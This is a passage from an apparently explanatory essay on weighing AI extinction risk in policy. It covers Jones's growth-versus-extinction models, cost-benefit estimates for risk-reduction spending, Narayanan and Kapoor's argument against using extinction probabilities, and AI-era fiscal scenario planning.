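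| Cost of the measure | Threshold | Forecaster who says 0.1% | Forecaster who says 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.05% | Act | Act |
| $100 billion | 1% | Don't act | Act |
| $2 trillion | 20% | Don't act | Don't act |

The hundredfold disagreement changes the decision only for the $100 billion measure, because its threshold lies between the two forecasts. The forecasters can agree on the other two measures without settling whose forecast is right.

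Few measures are certain to work, and the chance of failure reduces the expected loss a measure avoids. If the $5 billion measure would prevent only one catastrophe in ten, its threshold rises to 0.5 percent and the forecasters no longer agree about it. People who agree on the probability of catastrophe can also reach different decisions if they disagree about how well a measure works.

### Growth against extinction

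The rule treats a $10 trillion loss as exactly ten times as bad as a $1 trillion loss, which is a poor assumption when the choice is between great wealth and death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) instead modelled how much people value extra money as they get richer.

In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ that everyone dies. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

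δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the expected loss is 6 percent of a year's consumption and the gain is 10, so society should continue. At a 2 percent risk the loss is 12 percent and society should stop at once. Here even a twofold disagreement about the risk is decisive.

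As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and v rises. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, the γ of the interest-rate formula. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, Jones's assumptions give

v = 6 + ln c, if γ = 1

v = (6 + 1/(γ − 1)) × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ − 1), if γ is above 1

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, society should stop using AI when v reaches 10. The table shows what happens by then.

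| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption when society stops | Years of using AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

The results differ so much because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1 but not when γ is 1. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American life today is 6, no amount of money can raise well-being above 7 if γ is 2.

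In a second model, the whole risk comes at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. Adopting AI is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below

1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

The next table gives this maximum acceptable risk for different benefits. Longer lives means an average of 200 years.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
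|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2, infinite consumption would raise well-being from 6 to 7, which alone would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would eventually bring much of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is only 7.1 percent. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more because their benefit has no such ceiling.

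Suppose two people both expect AI to bring 10 percent growth, no extra years of life and a 10 percent chance of extinction. The one with a γ near 1 should want to go ahead, and the one with a γ of 2 should want to stop. More research on AI would not settle their dispute, because they already agree on every forecast.

The risk a person would accept also depends on income. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5 instead of 6. In the first model, that person would accept a 2 percent yearly risk for 10 percent growth, while the average American would not.

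Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy a long future. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because every later generation would benefit and the population would be larger. The higher figure assumes that a larger population is better in proportion to its size, which many people would reject.

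Jones finds the results for a γ of 1 or less unappealing, and much of the economics literature uses higher values. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a γ above 1 makes almost any risk of extinction unacceptable however fast the economy grows. But economists estimate γ from everyday choices about saving and risk, and nobody knows whether those choices are a good guide to decisions that risk everyone's life.

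Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a blog post, adds a pause to his model, and a later correction to the post found that some delay is best in certain cases. Jones counts a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than his tables suggest.

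### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spending about 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified if that risk is spread over twenty years, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if people care nothing for future generations.

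He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The comparison shows that a society will accept a loss this large in an emergency, but not that the loss was justified. It is also limited because people in 2020 could already see the virus killing others.

How much to spend on reducing AI risk depends heavily on how much risk the money removes. According to *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investor's blog post about Jones's paper, optimal spending in the paper's model is 5.9 percent of GDP a year if spending can remove a fifth of the risk, and much more if it can remove half. Including the value of future generations raises the optimal level to 29.5 percent.

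A programme to reduce extinction risk that spent 1 percent of US GDP a year for ten years would cost about $3.2 trillion. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so by this rough calculation the programme would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.09 percentage points. The median worried expert in Rosenberg and colleagues' project put the risk at 20 percent, so the programme would need to remove less than half a percent of that risk. The median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent, so the programme would need to remove more than three-quarters of it, which is hard to believe of any programme. But the sceptic could still support a programme that cost a hundredth as much, since it would need to remove less than 1 percent of the risk.

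So the case for some spending doesn't depend on the worried experts being right, or on the welfare of people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley make this point about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, arguing that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. The weakest part of all these calculations is the estimate of effectiveness, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of extinction.

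### The case against using extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to putting any of these probabilities into a policy calculation. Their argument has six steps:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. If it relies on a probability, it must be able to explain where the number came from.
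2. Past events can't supply the number. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to AI extinction has happened.
3. Theory can't supply it either. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. They have no such model of technological progress and politics.
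4. The published numbers are therefore guesses, and they differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it near zero.
5. Track records can't show whose guesses to trust, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and ordinary scores hardly penalise people who overestimate rare events.
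6. The guesses are probably too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting.

They conclude that governments should reject policies that make sense only if the risk is great and urgent, especially restrictions on AI development. They favour policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. They don't object to forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, since people can check these forecasts.

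Steps 2 to 4 are convincing. Carlsmith's six premises make a forecast easier to examine, but he still had to guess the probability of each one.

Step 5 is partly overstated. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. These numbers are large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If researchers asked only about rare events, they could detect the error with far fewer forecasts. A forecaster who gave a 1 percent chance to each of 2,000 events whose true probabilities averaged 0.5 percent would expect about twenty to happen and see about ten. However, the main point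 of step 5 still holds, because accuracy on other rare events might not carry over to extinction.

Step 6 considers only why forecasters might overestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate it, but they find these less persuasive and leave them out. They think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

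The main reply is that a government can't avoid acting on some probability. If it rejects the $100 billion measure in the first table because of its cost, it is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 percent, and if it adopts the measure, it is acting as if the chance were higher. Leaving that probability unstated makes the assumption harder to examine. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let others hold people accountable for their predictions.

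The reply shows that every decision implies a range of probabilities, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate reliable. A government may also refuse a measure for reasons unrelated to probability, for example because it would violate people's rights.

A reader who commented on the essay pointed out a more damaging problem, which is that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they are "likely to increase x-risk", as the essay claims. The reader agreed that policies should be useful if the risk is negligible, but asked why they shouldn't also have to be useful if it is high.

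Another commenter pointed out that a probability of extinction doesn't show what a policy would change. With climate change, researchers can estimate what would happen if nobody tried to cut emissions. There is no equivalent for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them. Jones's spending estimate has the same gap. Even if a forecast of extinction were perfectly reliable, a government would still need an estimate of how much each policy would reduce the risk to decide which to adopt.

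### Planning for several outcomes

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem of timing an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its risks accumulates, so governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, and those that wait may leave people unprotected. The report doesn't recommend particular laws, but it describes the value of using several layers of safeguards so that one failure doesn't have to lead to disaster. If the feared harms never came, society would have taken precautions it didn't need.

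Economists can also plan without choosing one forecast. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe four possible futures for the United States but give no probabilities, because they consider them extremely hard to estimate. The table shows how each future differs from the Congressional Budget Office's projections, in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056.

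| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year, businesses outside farming | Unemployment / labour force participation | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | No change | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% higher | 136% of GDP |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | No change | The richest fifth | 16% higher | 126% |
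| Lost jobs and new jobs | 0.5 points | Up 1 point / down 1 point | The richest fifth | 16% higher | About 126% |
| Lasting job losses | 1 point | Up 2 points / down 4 points | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 35% higher | 126% |

The fourth scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second but leaves the same debt, because the government taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. In all four scenarios the debt is still larger than it is now, so policymakers can conclude, without deciding which scenario is most likely, that growth of this size won't solve the debt problem.

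Dynan and colleagues compare three ways to respond:

- **Waiting** lets the government design a policy for the problem that actually appears. But when Chinese imports cost many American factory workers their jobs in the 2000s, much of the policy debate began only after the damage was entrenched.
- **Insurance** means starting small programmes now that the government could expand later. One would offer training and wage insurance, which pays people part of the difference if they lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Another would buy a modest amount of company shares for the public.
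- **Automatic triggers** would start such programmes only if, for example, unemployment stayed above a set level.

They don't estimate what these policies would cost if AI turned out to be harmless, but they think the cost might be low. Better retraining would still help people who lose jobs to trade and other technologies, although past American programmes have had mixed results. Public shareholdings could lose the government money, but keeping the purchases small would limit the losses. A trigger costs little until it operates, but an ordinary recession could set it off.

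By contrast, a universal basic income of $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest, to guard against job losses that might never happen.

Restricting help to people who lose jobs because of AI would save money, but officials would have to identify them. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok compared five measures of exposure to AI and found that they disagree most about jobs that people often consider at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

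Policies that work in all four scenarios may still fail outside them. Even in the most disruptive scenario, unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points, far less than Amodei forecasts, and none of the scenarios includes explosive growth or a catastrophe. The Center Square reports that Elmendorf sees no sign that Congress has begun to prepare even for the milder cases.

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Two days after its release it had almost 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It calls for research on the economics of such AI, and for incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer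 AI towards complementing people.

Brynjolfsson helped organise the statement and Acemoglu signed it, although Lichtenberg reports Brynjolfsson saying that many of Acemoglu's productivity projections puzzle him. They could both sign because the statement says only what AI "may" and "could" do, and people can agree to prepare for a large transformation without agreeing on how likely it is. Acemoglu also has reasons to act that don't depend on high productivity. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI will probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade, and he wants companies to stop pursuing AGI, which he sees as a plan to replace people.

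The economist John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and he blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it.

His objection is weak against the call for research, which would cost little even if AI changed almost nothing. It is much stronger against steering, because rules that delayed a useful technology could do more harm than they were meant to prevent. The organisers answer that waiting does harm too. Korinek, another organiser, says in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". But the statement includes no specific rule, so nobody can calculate how much harm its steering would do or at what probability it would be worthwhile.
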